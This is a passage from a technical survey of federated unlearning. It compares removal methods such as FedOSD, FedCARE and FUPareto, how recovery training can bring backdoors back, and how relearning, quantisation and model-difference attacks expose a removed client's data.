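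These savings depend on a loose guarantee. The experiments used ε = 10 and δ = 0.01. Since e^10 is about 22,000, an outcome that is almost certain after removal could have a probability of only 1 in 22,000 after retraining. The standard theorem behind the noise formula applies only to ε below 1, and at ε = 10 the prescribed noise gives a δ of about 0.04 instead of 0.01.

For neural networks, the guarantee rests on experiments rather than on the theorem. The theorem requires B above 1, but Fraboni and colleagues set it to 1. They justify this with experiments in which the bound held in every case. A value even slightly above 1 would make the method impractical. With B = 1.01 and five local steps per round, the bound would multiply an influence from the first round by about 21,000 after 200 rounds, and the server would have to go back almost to the start of training.

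SIFU requires nothing from the leaving client, and the server needs only one saved model and a few numbers per client. It also works with masked updates, because each client can calculate its own Δ, but the server then has to trust that value. Most of the work falls to the remaining clients, who must retrain from the point of rollback. A client that contributed strongly from the beginning exceeds the threshold early, so removing it can take almost as much work as full retraining.

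### Noise after subtraction or a Newton step

*FedRecovery* (2023) avoids that retraining. The server takes the leaving client's contributions to past gradients, called gradient residuals, and subtracts a weighted sum of them from the shared model. It then adds Gaussian noise to make the result statistically indistinguishable from the retrained model. According to Liu and colleagues, the weights reflect how much each contribution lowered the shared model's loss. The method does not assume that the loss is convex and needs no recovery rounds.

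Reversal needs stored updates, and adding noise only hides the skew without removing it. If skew keeps growing, as in the worked example, noise large enough to hide it would eventually drown out what the model had learned. The published tests used pre-trained networks on small collections of digits and photographs, where the clients may not have moved the weights far.

Certified removal applies the same idea to the Newton step described earlier, and adds noise to mask the error that remains because the loss is not exactly quadratic. Wu, Tao and colleagues studied a federation without a server in which each client removes m of its n examples, and noise with a standard deviation proportional to m/n is enough. This is attractive when a client removes only a few examples, but when it withdraws everything, m/n is 1 and the noise no longer shrinks as the client's dataset grows.

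The number of steps a certificate requires depends partly on its definition of indistinguishability. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) proves that one noisy Newton step is enough when the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples. An earlier analysis used a different definition and concluded that removing even a single example takes at least two steps.

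*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) requires neither the Newton step nor convexity. The operator trains the model further on retained data, limiting the size of the gradients or of the model's weights and adding noise at every step. The first noisy step provides a weak guarantee, and each later one strengthens it. In a federation, the remaining clients could carry out these steps as recovery rounds, which would then remove the departing client's influence as well as restore accuracy. However, the noise slows the recovery of accuracy.

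## Damage to the remaining clients and how recovery training repairs it

Unbounded ascent and plain subtraction do the most damage to the remaining clients, but even a careful reversal does some harm when clients have learned the same things. Smaller steps don't solve this, since they reduce the forgetting as much as the damage.

### When gradients conflict

Let a be the gradient of the leaving client's loss at the current model, and r the gradient of a remaining client's loss. An ascent step of small size η moves the weights by η × a. To first order, it raises the leaving client's loss by η × (a · a) and changes the remaining client's loss by η × (a · r). The dot product a · r is the sum of the products of matching entries, and it is positive when the two gradients are less than 90° apart. Raising one client's loss then raises the other's too, which is a gradient conflict. (Some papers define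 a conflict by a negative dot product, because their leaving client minimises a special forgetting loss, whose gradient has the opposite sign.)

Take a model with two weights, a = (3, 1) and r = (1, 2). The dot product is 3 + 2 = 5, so the clients conflict. Subtracting from a its component along r removes the harm:

d = a − (a · r)/(r · r) × r = (3, 1) − 5/5 × (1, 2) = (2, −1)

Since d · r = 0, a small step along d leaves the remaining client's loss unchanged. But a · d is only 5, compared with 10 for a · a, so the projection removes half of the forgetting. In general, it keeps a fraction sin²θ of the forgetting, where θ is the angle between the gradients a and r, here 45°. At 80° it keeps 97%, and at 10° only 3%.

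The methods below use different versions of this idea. The changes in loss are per unit of step size.

| Direction of the step | Vector | Leaving client's loss | Remaining client's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | (3, 1) | +10 | +5 |
| Projected | (2, −1) | +5 | 0 |
| Projected, then stretched to the original length | (2.83, −1.41) | +7.1 | 0 |
| Common direction that improves both goals | (0.6, −0.8) | +1 | −1 |

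The common direction is a weighted compromise between forgetting and ordinary training. Moving the same distance along it produces only about a third as much forgetting as plain ascent.

As with task vectors, an update at a right angle protects the remaining client only over short distances. Methods therefore recompute the projection as they go, but some damage still builds up.

In the worked example with one weight, the leaving client's gradient at the compromise, w = 2, is −2 and the remaining client's is +2. Because these gradients are opposed, ascent on the leaving client's loss at first helps the remaining client. It starts to harm the remaining client only when w falls below 0, the retrained model. With small steps, a rule that blocks only harmful movement would stop the ascent there. A rule that requires movement at a right angle to the remaining client's gradient could not move the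 model at all, because no such direction exists with a single weight.

### Similar clients and clients with different classes

When all clients' data follows the same distribution (the IID setting), the clients rely on the same features, so gradient ascent that damages those features harms all of them. A projection meant to protect the remaining clients then has to discard most of the ascent direction. The remainder mainly affects what the model memorised about the leaving client's own examples. When each client holds only some classes, the harm to a remaining client depends on which classes it shares with the leaving client.

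In *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this for projected gradient ascent on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. The table gives the nine remaining clients' average accuracy in per cent, with the worst and best clients' accuracy in brackets.

| Classes per client | Before removal | Right after projected ascent |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 73.1 (70.9–75.6) | 27.1 (24.5–28.5) |
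| Five | 65.8 (62.9–68.3) | 38.8 (0.0–88.9) |
| Two | 58.9 (44.1–76.5) | 20.2 (0.0–89.8) |

The remaining clients all lost about the same amount of accuracy when the data was evenly divided. When each client held five classes, one client's accuracy fell to zero, while another's rose well above anything the original model had achieved. The model had probably stopped predicting the leaving client's classes, so it had fewer wrong classes to choose from when tested on a client that held only the other classes.

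Conflicts were common even when clients held different classes. When each client had a fifth of the classes, a round of projected ascent conflicted with an average of 7.4 of the nine remaining clients on MNIST and 7.9 on CIFAR-100. Pan and colleagues did not publish this count for evenly divided data, so it is unclear how much more common conflicts are in that case.

### Steering the ascent around the other clients

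Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace based Federated Unlearning* (SFU), preserve each layer's outputs on the remaining clients' data. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, so a change ΔW does not affect the output if ΔW × x = 0. In SFU, the remaining clients run some of their data through the model and send the server the inputs to each layer. The server finds the main directions in those inputs and removes them from the leaving client's ascent update.

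The first layer's inputs are the clients' images. SFU multiplies them by random factors before sending them, but this only makes an image brighter or darker, and Pan and colleagues warn that attackers could easily recover the data.

SFU's results were uneven even in the original tests, which used ten clients with similar data. On MNIST, a convolutional network kept 99.3% accuracy after the removal, compared with 92.3% after plain ascent. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network fell from 72.8% to 57.8%, barely above the 57.5% after plain ascent, and a ResNet fell from 76.1% to 44.6%. When Pan and colleagues reran SFU on evenly divided Fashion-MNIST, accuracy dropped from 89.8% to 16.9%. *Subspace Based Federated Unlearning* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, replaces the layer inputs with the remaining clients' gradient directions.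 Each client then needs only one round of local training and sends gradient information.

FedOSD, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, also projects against gradients. In each removal round:

1. Every remaining client sends the gradient of its ordinary loss.
2. The leaving client sends the gradient of a forgetting loss, −log(1 − p/2), where p is the probability of the correct answer.
3. The server takes the direction that lowers the forgetting loss and removes everything that lies along any remaining client's gradient.
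4. It stretches the result back to its original length and moves the model along it.

Nine remaining clients rule out at most nine directions among thousands or millions, so the update almost always has a usable direction left. The forgetting loss lies between 0 and log 2, and its gradient shrinks as p approaches zero. Dividing p by 2 matters at the start, when p is close to 1. Without the division, the examples the model fit best would produce the largest gradients, and in a test of that variant, accuracy collapsed early in the removal.

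Pan and colleagues replaced parts of FedOSD one at a time. These are the results on CIFAR-10 right after the removal, with five classes per client:

| Version | Remaining clients' accuracy | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.8% | 75.4% |
| FedOSD | 60.2% | 0.0% |
| No projection | 39.1% | 0.0% |
| Random direction at right angles to the others' gradients | 56.6% | 0.9% |
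| Common direction that improves every client's goal | 69.7% | 33.1% |
| Ordinary ascent instead of the forgetting loss | 22.4% | 0.0% |

The projection preserved 21 points of accuracy without visibly reducing forgetting, although a backdoor is an easy case. The common direction improved the model for the remaining clients but left much of the backdoor in place.

FedOSD requires all the remaining clients to take part in the removal, which lasted up to 100 rounds in these tests. The server also needs each client's individual gradient, so FedOSD can't be used with secure aggregation.

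### Projecting without the remaining clients

*FedCARE* does not involve the remaining clients until recovery. The server first uses only the shared model to train a generator that produces artificial examples of each class. It sends the generator to the leaving client, which computes one gradient on the artificial examples and another on its own data. If the two gradients conflict, the client removes the harmful component from its ascent step, as in the calculation above; otherwise it leaves the step unchanged. FedOSD, by contrast, also discards movement that would help the remaining clients.

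On unevenly divided CIFAR-10, with accuracy measured after recovery, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy on the leaving client's classes | Accuracy on other classes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 78.6% | 81.6% | 7,892 s |
| FedOSD | 73.3% | 83.1% | 487 s |
| *FedCARE* | 78.5% | 81.3% | 125 s |
| *FedCARE* without projection | 67.0% | 77.2% | – |

The times cover only removal and recovery. Without the projection, most of the damage was to the classes the leaving client had held, which other clients may hold too. FedOSD also ended about 5 points too low on those classes.

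The artificial examples stand in for data that the leaving client cannot see, but they come from a model that client helped train. In the worked example, a generator built from the model at w = 2 would produce data that favour w = 2. As soon as ascent moved w below 2, this reference would conflict with the leaving client's gradient, and the projection would halt the removal well short of 0. A network has many other directions to move in, but the reference may still preserve part of the leaving client's contribution. Removal also depends on the quality of the generator. When the *FedCARE* tests used a normalisation method in the generator that was less suited to uneven data, a planted backdoor still worked 33.5% of the time.

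### Weighting the clients' gradients

*FUPareto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses both the common direction and the projection. The server looks for a weighted combination of all the clients' gradients that both increases forgetting and lowers the remaining clients' losses. Each client reports its new loss, a single number, so that the server can check the step. When no step does both, the server switches for one round to the projected direction, which produces more forgetting but no longer helps the remaining clients. It then returns to the common direction.

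FUPareto lets several clients leave together. When five of 20 clients left a CIFAR-100 federation, the backdoor success rate fell from 64.1% to 1.5% after recovery, and the remaining clients' average accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.0%. With FedOSD, the backdoor success rate was 7.3% and accuracy was 43.7%. Accuracy could rise above its original level because the common steps also train the model for the remaining clients. On traffic signs, FUPareto had a lower backdoor success rate than FedOSD (1.4% compared with 4.7%) but slightly lower accuracy (94.4% compared with 95.5%). In a CIFAR-10 test where three of ten clients left, omitting the projection lowered the remaining clients' accuracy from 63.9% to 43.6%.

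Nguyen, Hansaja and colleagues (2026), in *Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient Conflict Mitigation*, prepare for removal during the original training. Their method, FOUL, divides the feature-extracting part of the network in two. One part learns features that look the same in every client's data, and the other learns what is particular to some clients. When clients leave, everyone sends gradients for the second part only, which takes 16.0 MB per round instead of 42.7. The server then computes

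combined gradient = average gradient + κ × length of average gradient × direction of (remaining clients' weighted gradient − leaving clients' weighted gradient)

It chooses the weights by solving a small optimisation problem, and moves the model against the combined gradient.

The paper's supplement reports good results with κ = 0.5, which makes the correction half as long as the average gradient. That may be too short to reverse the leaving client's contribution. In the two-weight example, where the average gradient is (2, 1.5), a step with κ = 0.5 would still lower the leaving client's loss, whatever weights the server chose. FOUL's tests were more favourable than this example because the leaving clients were a minority with distinctive data. The 20 clients held four kinds of picture, such as photographs and sketches, and the five clients with one kind left together.

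On PACS, one of these collections, FOUL's forget accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 70.5% for the retrained model and 72.9% for FedOSD. Even without gradient matching, the divided network's forget accuracy was 69.5%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the preparation, which an operator cannot add after a client has asked to leave.

### Recovery can bring the client back

Halimi and colleagues, among others, use recovery rounds that restore accuracy quickly but may also restore the removed client's influence. After a removal, the remaining clients' losses are high, and training moves the weights towards a nearby region where those losses are low. If the removal moved the model only a short distance, that region may be the one it came from.

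A rise in forget accuracy doesn't prove that the model has relearned the removed client's contribution, since the model may have improved overall. The return of a backdoor is clearer evidence.

In an early comparison, *An Empirical Study of Federated Unlearning*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2023) found that the timing of the removal request mattered. Five clients with similar data trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and one of them planted a backdoor. When that client left after 100 rounds, projected ascent cut clean accuracy from 76.5% to 56.7%, and 30 recovery rounds raised it to 80.5%. The backdoor success rate stayed at 10.0%, about the same as for the retrained model. When the client left after only 20 rounds, the backdoor returned during recovery and eventually worked almost every time. With FedEraser, the backdoor did not return in either case. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues advise retraining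 for early requests, since there is little training to repeat.

They also let the client rejoin with its backdoor. When the client first returned, the trigger worked 67% of the time after projected ascent and 0% of the time in the retrained model. They count such a fast return as an advantage. But clean accuracy had dropped to 48.7% in one model and 29.5% in the other, so the two were hardly comparable at that point. After 30 rounds, the backdoor worked about 98% of the time in both.

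Later tests show that reversion can still occur when a client is removed late in training. Li and colleagues removed a client after 100 rounds on evenly divided CIFAR-10. Plain ascent reduced the backdoor success rate of a convolutional network to 0.4%, but ten recovery rounds brought it back to 26.5%. Pan and colleagues trained for 2,000 rounds before the removal. With five classes per client, projected ascent eliminated the backdoor, but recovery raised its success rate to 60.2%. During recovery, the weights moved closer to those of the original model.

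### Recovery that cannot turn back

FedOSD therefore restricts the recovery rounds. Each remaining client compares its gradient with the line from the old model to the current one. If its update would move the model closer to the old one, the client removes that component and rescales the rest to the original length before sending it. The table shows the results on three datasets when Pan and colleagues left out this restriction. Each cell gives the backdoor success rate after recovery, followed by the remaining clients' accuracy, both in per cent.

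| Recovery | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 2.1 / 87.4 | 2.4 / 65.9 | 5.6 / 45.8 |
| Ordinary | 24.4 / 87.8 | 34.0 / 65.5 | 13.8 / 46.2 |

The restriction barely reduced accuracy. It could reduce it more in other cases, because it treats every move towards the old model as undoing the removal. If a reversal in the worked example overshoots to w = −2, recovery should bring the model back to 0. The old model, at w = 2, lies in the same direction, so the rule would block recovery entirely. Recovery training in a network may find another route, but that route isn't guaranteed to lead to the retrained model.

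*FedCARE* limits recovery in two ways. The remaining clients freeze the feature-extracting layers as the removal left them and train only the final classifier. The server then filters out any component of the combined update that points back to the old classifier. On unevenly divided CIFAR-10, the backdoor success rate after recovery was 45.8% with neither restriction, 20.7% with freezing alone and zero with both. With the server's filter alone, it was 29.6% in the paper's results table but 36.6% in its text. Much of the backdoor seems to depend on the earlier layers, which a filter on the classifier cannot protect. But freezing those layers also prevents recovery from repairing any damage the removal did to them.

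During recovery, FUPareto adds distance from the old model as another goal for the server to balance. Wang and colleagues intend this to keep the model away from its old state, but with the signs in the printed formula, the step would move the model closer to it. The backdoor success rate still stayed below 3% after recovery in all their tests with 20 clients. The removal itself may have moved the model far enough from its old state, or the code may differ from the formula.

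### Which clients bear the loss

Average accuracy can hide large drops for individual clients. On CIFAR-10 with two classes per client, projected ascent followed by recovery brought the remaining clients' average accuracy to 59.9%, slightly above the original 58.9%. But the lowest accuracy for any client fell from 44.1% before the removal to 33.1% after recovery.

FedOSD spread the final losses more evenly across clients, though not during the removal. In the same setting, its worst-off client's accuracy fell to 25.5% and recovered to 45.6%. With five classes per client, the lowest accuracy fell from 62.9% to 43.3% and recovered to 62.7%. Stopping after the removal would leave some clients with a much worse model, even though no step conflicted with their gradients to first order.

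The advantage depended on the size of the federation. With 50 clients and five classes each, the worst-off client had 64.0% accuracy after projected ascent and recovery, compared with 59.5% for FedOSD and 57.0% originally. A single client has less influence on the model in a larger federation, so removing that influence leaves less damage for recovery training to repair.

FUPareto includes an explicit fairness goal, but it did not always keep accuracy even across the remaining clients. When five of 20 clients left the traffic-sign federation, the standard deviation of accuracy across those remaining rose from 1.7 to 4.8 points with FUPareto, compared with 2.1 with FedOSD. A wider search for the step size reduced FUPareto's figure to 2.3.

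Equal losses are not necessarily the right target, because a remaining client that shares rare classes with the leaving one benefited from its data and would lose some accuracy under retraining too. Pan and colleagues' experiments cannot show how much, because they retrained for only 200 rounds after training the original model for 2,000. With five classes per client, the retrained model averaged 58.3% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for the original, but the gap may reflect the shorter training as much as the missing data. So when FedOSD restores every remaining client to roughly its original accuracy, it may have repaired the damage, or it may have kept some of the benefit of the leaving client's data that should have been removed.

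## What remains of the client after reversal

A model can recover its accuracy for the remaining clients and still carry traces of the client that left. There are four kinds of trace, and each needs a different test.

| Trace | What it looks like | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete removal | Outputs on the forget data stay closer to the original model's than the retrained model's do | Forget accuracy and membership inference, compared with the retrained model |
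| Excessive removal | Loss on the forget data is higher than in a model that never saw them | The same measures, counting errors in both directions |
| Dormant knowledge | The model seems to have forgotten, but brief training or rounding of its weights restores the knowledge | Speed of relearning, and accuracy after rounding |
| Trace of the deletion | The difference between the old and new models exposes the client's update | Attempts to reconstruct data from that difference |

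### Too little removal and too much

The familiar problem is incomplete removal, as when PUF left a gap of more than 4 points on evenly divided CIFAR-100. Excessive removal is easier to overlook because it looks like success. In the worked example, overshooting to w = −2 raised the loss on the forget data to 18. Someone who knows that similar unseen data produce a loss of about 8 could infer that the operator had pushed the model away from the forget data in particular.

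Some membership tests give better scores to methods that remove too much of a client's influence. To evaluate FedEraser, Liu, Ma and colleagues trained an attack classifier on the original model's outputs and took worse attack performance to mean that less of the client's influence remained. FedEraser rebuilds the model, so it is unlikely to remove too much. But gradient ascent may raise the loss on the client's data so much that the classifier no longer identifies it as training data, which this test counts as successful removal.

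Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, used a score that separates the two errors. It relies on the AUC of a membership inference attack, which is 0.5 when the attack cannot distinguish the forget data from unseen text:

privacy score = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

A score of zero indicates a match with retraining, a negative score incomplete removal, and a positive score excessive removal. The paper's formula divides by the unlearned model's AUC, but some of its scores exceed 100%, which is possible only if the divisor is the retrained model's AUC.

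On a collection of BBC news articles, the original language model scored −99.8%, where the target is zero. Adding ordinary training on retained data to gradient ascent gave 87.1%, and adding it to NPO gave 107.2%, so both combinations removed far too much. When the added training instead kept the model's outputs on retained data close to the original's, the scores were −91.6% and −94.0%, hardly better than no removal. Gradient ascent and NPO alone scored closer to zero, at 40.4% and 14.5%, but they destroyed the model's knowledge of the retained articles.

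Excessive removal can make deleted data easier to identify than before. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to the language model Yi-6B for 100 successive removal requests. The AUC for distinguishing deleted data from retained data fell from 70.8% to 23.2%. An AUC that far below 50% does not indicate privacy, because an attacker who reversed every guess would get 76.8%, better than on the original model. The model was barely usable by then, however, and Xu and colleagues warn that this kind of attack becomes unreliable when all of a model's output probabilities collapse.

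### Knowledge that returns with training

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the forgetting lasted. They removed scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, then briefly fine-tuned the model on the same texts. The original model was 78.9% accurate on the forget data and 65.5% accurate on the retained data. The table shows the results after 100 requests, in per cent.

| Removal method | Forget, after removal | Forget, after relearning | Retained, after removal | Retained, after relearning |
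|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Ascent plus training on retained data | 3.6 | 81.2 | 3.1 | 65.1 |
| NPO | 51.0 | 82.7 | 52.3 | 65.5 |
| Training on random labels | 0.1 | 80.8 | 0.4 | 65.3 |
| Gradient ascent, six times the learning rate | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The second column alone is weak evidence, because fine-tuning on the forget data would also teach that data to a model that had never seen it. The last column is stronger evidence, because accuracy on the retained texts returned almost exactly to its original level even though the relearning data contained none of them. The model must have kept most of what it knew while its outputs were failing. Only the most aggressive ascent caused damage that relearning could not repair, and it also made the model unusable for everyone.

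Relearning does not need all the forget data. Xu and colleagues found that a tenth of it was enough to restore performance, and that retained or unrelated texts also worked, though more slowly. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), the attacker used text that did not contain the answer. One test used a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. The attacker fine-tuned it on the names of characters close to Hermione, but not hers, to try to bring back her name. Another test used gradient ascent on the small language model Phi-1.5. More relearning steps did not always make these attacks more successful.

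A different prompt can sometimes recover data that gradient ascent was meant to remove. Ren and colleagues cite a finding by Schwarzschild and colleagues on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. After gradient ascent, a model typically made up an answer to the full question but could still answer correctly when prompted with only part of the question. Ren and colleagues conclude that no theory guarantees that ascent removes data from a language model, and that it may only suppress the data.

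*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for the quick return. Inside a network, each input becomes a list of numbers, called its representation, and representations vary much more in some directions than in others. Under a linear approximation, relearning restores this share of what the removal changed along a direction:

share restored after T steps = 1 − exp(−c × variance × T)

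where c is a constant. If c times the variance is 1, relearning restores 90% in 2.3 steps. A direction with a hundredth of that variance takes 230 steps. A removal that mainly alters the dominant directions can therefore have a large effect on the outputs and still be quick to undo. The result assumes that the relearning data resemble the forget data.

In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), an attacker could recover the forgotten knowledge from models treated with every method tested, given enough fine-tuning on a mixture of forget and retained data. A score near 1 meant that the forgotten text was almost fully recoverable. All models started below 0.09. After ten passes, the most resistant method scored 0.752, NPO scored 0.820, and RMU, which scrambles internal representations, scored 0.999.

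In image classifiers, ordinary fine-tuning on a few forgotten examples recovers much less. But *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) shows that images of a forgotten class can remain clustered inside the network even when the final layer no longer predicts that class. Its attack uses the cluster's position to rebuild the part of the final layer that predicts the class. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) compares this attack with a new one that does not need the original images. It tests both on ten vision transformers, each of which had unlearned a different class by following the negative gradient. The older attack raised accuracy on the forgotten class from 0–2% to 58–94%, and the new one raised it to 68–96%.

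These results apply only loosely to client removal because the goal was to forget a whole class. A cluster is also weak evidence of leftover influence, since a network trained on other animals might group pictures of an animal that was not in its training data.

The fair comparison is between the unlearned and retrained models' speed of relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* defines a suitable measure:

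delay = sum over relearning steps of (error on forget data at that step − final error)

The delay should match that of the retrained model, but the paper treats a longer delay as better. In the worked example, the leaving client retrains the model in steps of 0.5, and each step halves the distance to w = 4 and so quarters the loss. Summing the losses gives a delay of 2.7 from the original model at w = 2, 10.7 from the retrained model at w = 0 and 24 from an overshoot to w = −2. Maximising the delay would therefore favour the overshoot over the target of 10.7.

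Xu and colleagues found one case in which unlearning seemed to resist relearning. The method combined gradient ascent with training on retained data and changed only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget data fell to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But relearning on unrelated text is a much weaker attack than relearning on the forget data, and accuracy on the retained data had also fallen by 14 points.

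### Knowledge that returns with rounding

Operators often store a model's weights at lower precision, so that it takes up less memory and runs faster. This is called quantisation. In its simplest form, it rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the step for N bits as

step = largest weight / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and a removal changes another weight from 0.23 to 0.21. With 4-bit quantization, the step is 0.1, so both values round to 0.2 and the change is lost. With 8 bits, the step is 0.00625 and the values remain distinct.

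Removal methods often keep changes this small to protect the model's other abilities. Typical learning rates for unlearning in language models are 10⁻⁵ or less, compared with about 10⁻⁴ or more in ordinary training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how rounding affects the result. The table shows how closely the models reproduced passages from the Harry Potter books and how well they answered questions about the BBC articles they were supposed to forget. Higher scores mean the model retained more of the material.

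| Model | Books, full precision | Books, 4 bits | News, full precision | News, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 13.6 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Ascent plus training on retained data | 0.0 | 17.9 | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| Ascent plus matching the original's outputs on retained data | 13.0 | 75.6 | 27.1 | 50.9 |
| NPO plus training on retained data | 0.4 | 66.0 | 46.1 | 51.4 |
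| NPO plus matching the original's outputs on retained data | 12.4 | 70.9 | 36.6 | 53.7 |

Across methods that protected the retained data, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding their weights to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. Two 4-bit schemes that choose the rounding to preserve accuracy on sample text brought back about as much knowledge as simple rounding.

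Rounding can even switch a single model from excessive to insufficient removal. NPO with training on retained data had a privacy score of 107.2% on the news articles at full precision, a sign of excessive removal. After rounding to 4 bits, it scored −99.8%, the same as the original model. The removal had left the old knowledge in place and added a conspicuous change, which rounding erased.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report a smaller rise on the news articles, from 13% to 54%. These figures match the four methods' average score for reproducing the articles word for word, as a share of the original model's score at full precision. But rounding also lowers the original model's score, from 58.4 to 34.2, and the four methods' average after rounding is 92% of that lower score.

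Larger changes survive rounding better but do more damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the network with the strongest gradients on the forget data. For ascent with output matching, this lowered the rounded model's score on the books from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the retrained model's 13.6. Its score on related knowledge it should have kept also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.

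Wang, Deng and colleagues attribute the problem to sharp curvature as well as small changes, because a removal that works only in a narrow region of weight space fails when rounding moves the model out of that region. They simulate the rounding of sensitive weights during ascent and update only selected layers. With output matching, the rounded model scored 33.0 on questions about the forgotten articles instead of 50.9. On questions about the retained articles it scored 38.9, down from 45.8.

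These tests mainly covered gradient ascent and NPO. The same arithmetic applies to a negated client update or a task vector: its effect survives only where it moves weights across a rounding boundary. Scaling up the change would preserve more of its effect, but would also do more damage to the remaining clients.

### What the difference between two models reveals

PUF's special round creates a trace that no test on the new model alone can detect. Substituting the formula for the new model gives

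old model − new model = old model − (old model − scale × update) = scale × update

Anyone who holds both models therefore has the leaving client's update, up to a constant factor. Dividing the difference between the models by the scale gives the exact update, and adding that to the old model gives the model the client trained on its own data. In the worked example, the difference between 2 and 0 is 2, so at scale 2 the update is 1. If the attacker also knows that the client took one step of size 0.5, the gradient at w = 2 must have been −2, so the client's optimum is 4, which is everything the client's data contributed.

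In many federations the server already sees each client's update, so the new risk comes from the other clients. They receive the model from before the removal and the one from the start of recovery, and the difference between the two reveals the removed client's update. Secure aggregation does not hide it, because only one update goes into the sum. If several clients leave in the same special round, the difference reveals only their weighted average.

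A regular round mixes in the remaining clients' updates, but this may hide less than it seems to. If training has converged and everyone takes part, those updates merely subtract the leaving client's weighted update once more. The difference between the models is then

(scale + 1) × share × leaving client's update

which is again proportional to the update. In the worked example, the regular round moved the model from 2 to −0.5, and (4 + 1) × 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Randomness in training and absent clients make the relation less exact in practice.

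Subtracting a task vector exposes that vector in the same way, and subtracting recorded updates exposes their sum. NoT negates the same layer whichever client leaves, so the negation reveals nothing about that client. Even after perfect retraining, someone who kept the old model can learn something about the client by comparing it with the new one. In the worked example, the difference between 2 and 0 still shows the direction in which the client had moved the model.

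Several studies have tried to reconstruct data from such information. Most use or adapt gradient inversion, in which an attacker starts with a random image, computes its gradient and adjusts the image until that gradient resembles the observed one. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning*, gave the attacker the old and new models and the server's log of client updates. The attack recovered recognisable CIFAR images after removal by FedEraser and somewhat less clear ones after full retraining.

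Each client in that test held a single image, and the attack gave the logged updates nine times as much weight as the difference between the models. An earlier method that relied on the difference alone produced much poorer images. The result is therefore stronger evidence of the danger of keeping logs than of the danger of comparing models. In a second test, on class unlearning, the attacker used only the two models and looked for the largest changes in the final layer. This identified the forgotten CIFAR-10 classes every time when there were up to three, and 80% of the time when there were four.

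*DRAUN* (Lamri, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a server reconstructs a client's images from an unlearning update that the client sends it directly. The server does not know which removal method the client used, so it simulates both plain ascent and ascent combined with training on retained data, and keeps whichever matches better. The attack assumes that the server knows the images' labels. On four datasets, it produced images that closely resembled the originals, while a method designed for centralised models recovered nothing meaningful. Lamri and colleagues note that the signal is weaker when the attacker has to read it from the shared model, because other clients' updates soon overwrite it and removal often takes several rounds. A special round of PUF removes that protection by applying one undiluted update.

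Proof of removal can leak data too. In *Verifiably Forgotten?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a client that has used projected gradient ascent shows an auditor how the gradient for each forgotten example changed. The auditor trains a network on other data to turn such changes into images. On CIFAR-10, the average squared pixel error was more than 88% lower than with an earlier attack. Gradients for single examples reveal much more than an update that combines thousands of them. The audit as printed is also a poor test because it accepts any change below a threshold, so an unchanged model would pass.

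*DRAGD* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also reconstructed deleted data from gradients before and after removal, with better results on complex images such as faces when the attacker had similar public data. The evidence is therefore strongest for clients with few examples and for attackers with detailed records. It would be harder to recover individual scans from a hospital's update over thousands of them. But the update might still show what kinds of patient the hospital treats, and an attacker could run membership tests on the recovered local model.

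Enough noise can hide the client's update. Suppose a server adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each of a ResNet-18's 11 million weights, giving the noise a total length of about 3.3. If the client's update has length 1, a special round with scale 2 adds a signal of length 2, and the cosine similarity between the observed difference and the update is about 0.52. With a scale of 20 it would be 0.99, so the noise has to grow with the scale. Zhou and Zhu suggest adding noise to the updates or deleting their least important entries, but warn that either can reduce accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead change the direction of the gradient differences and preserve their length, the only property the auditor checks.

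Certified removal adds noise to hide how the cleaned model differs from a retrained one, not how it differs from the old one.

### What backdoor and membership tests miss

A planted backdoor is easy to remove, because a reversal can weaken it without removing anything the other clients need. A backdoor test also cannot detect overshooting, because the target success rate is already close to zero. A backdoor that survives is good evidence that removal failed, but its disappearance is only weak evidence that the reversal removed the influence of ordinary examples that resemble other clients' data.

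Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same method. For example, Mahdavi and colleagues' removal method reduced a membership attack to chance but left most of a backdoor in place.

Another weakness of average membership scores is that they can be nearly identical for models with very different forget accuracies. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* reports a comparison in which a ResNet had to forget a random 30% of its TinyImageNet training images. The retrained model had a membership score of 0.874 and a forget accuracy of 47.0%. A method called SCRUB had the same membership score, but its forget accuracy was 64.2%, 17 points above the retrained model's. All seven methods and variants had membership scores between 0.869 and 0.877, although their forget accuracies ranged from 50.7% to 64.2%.

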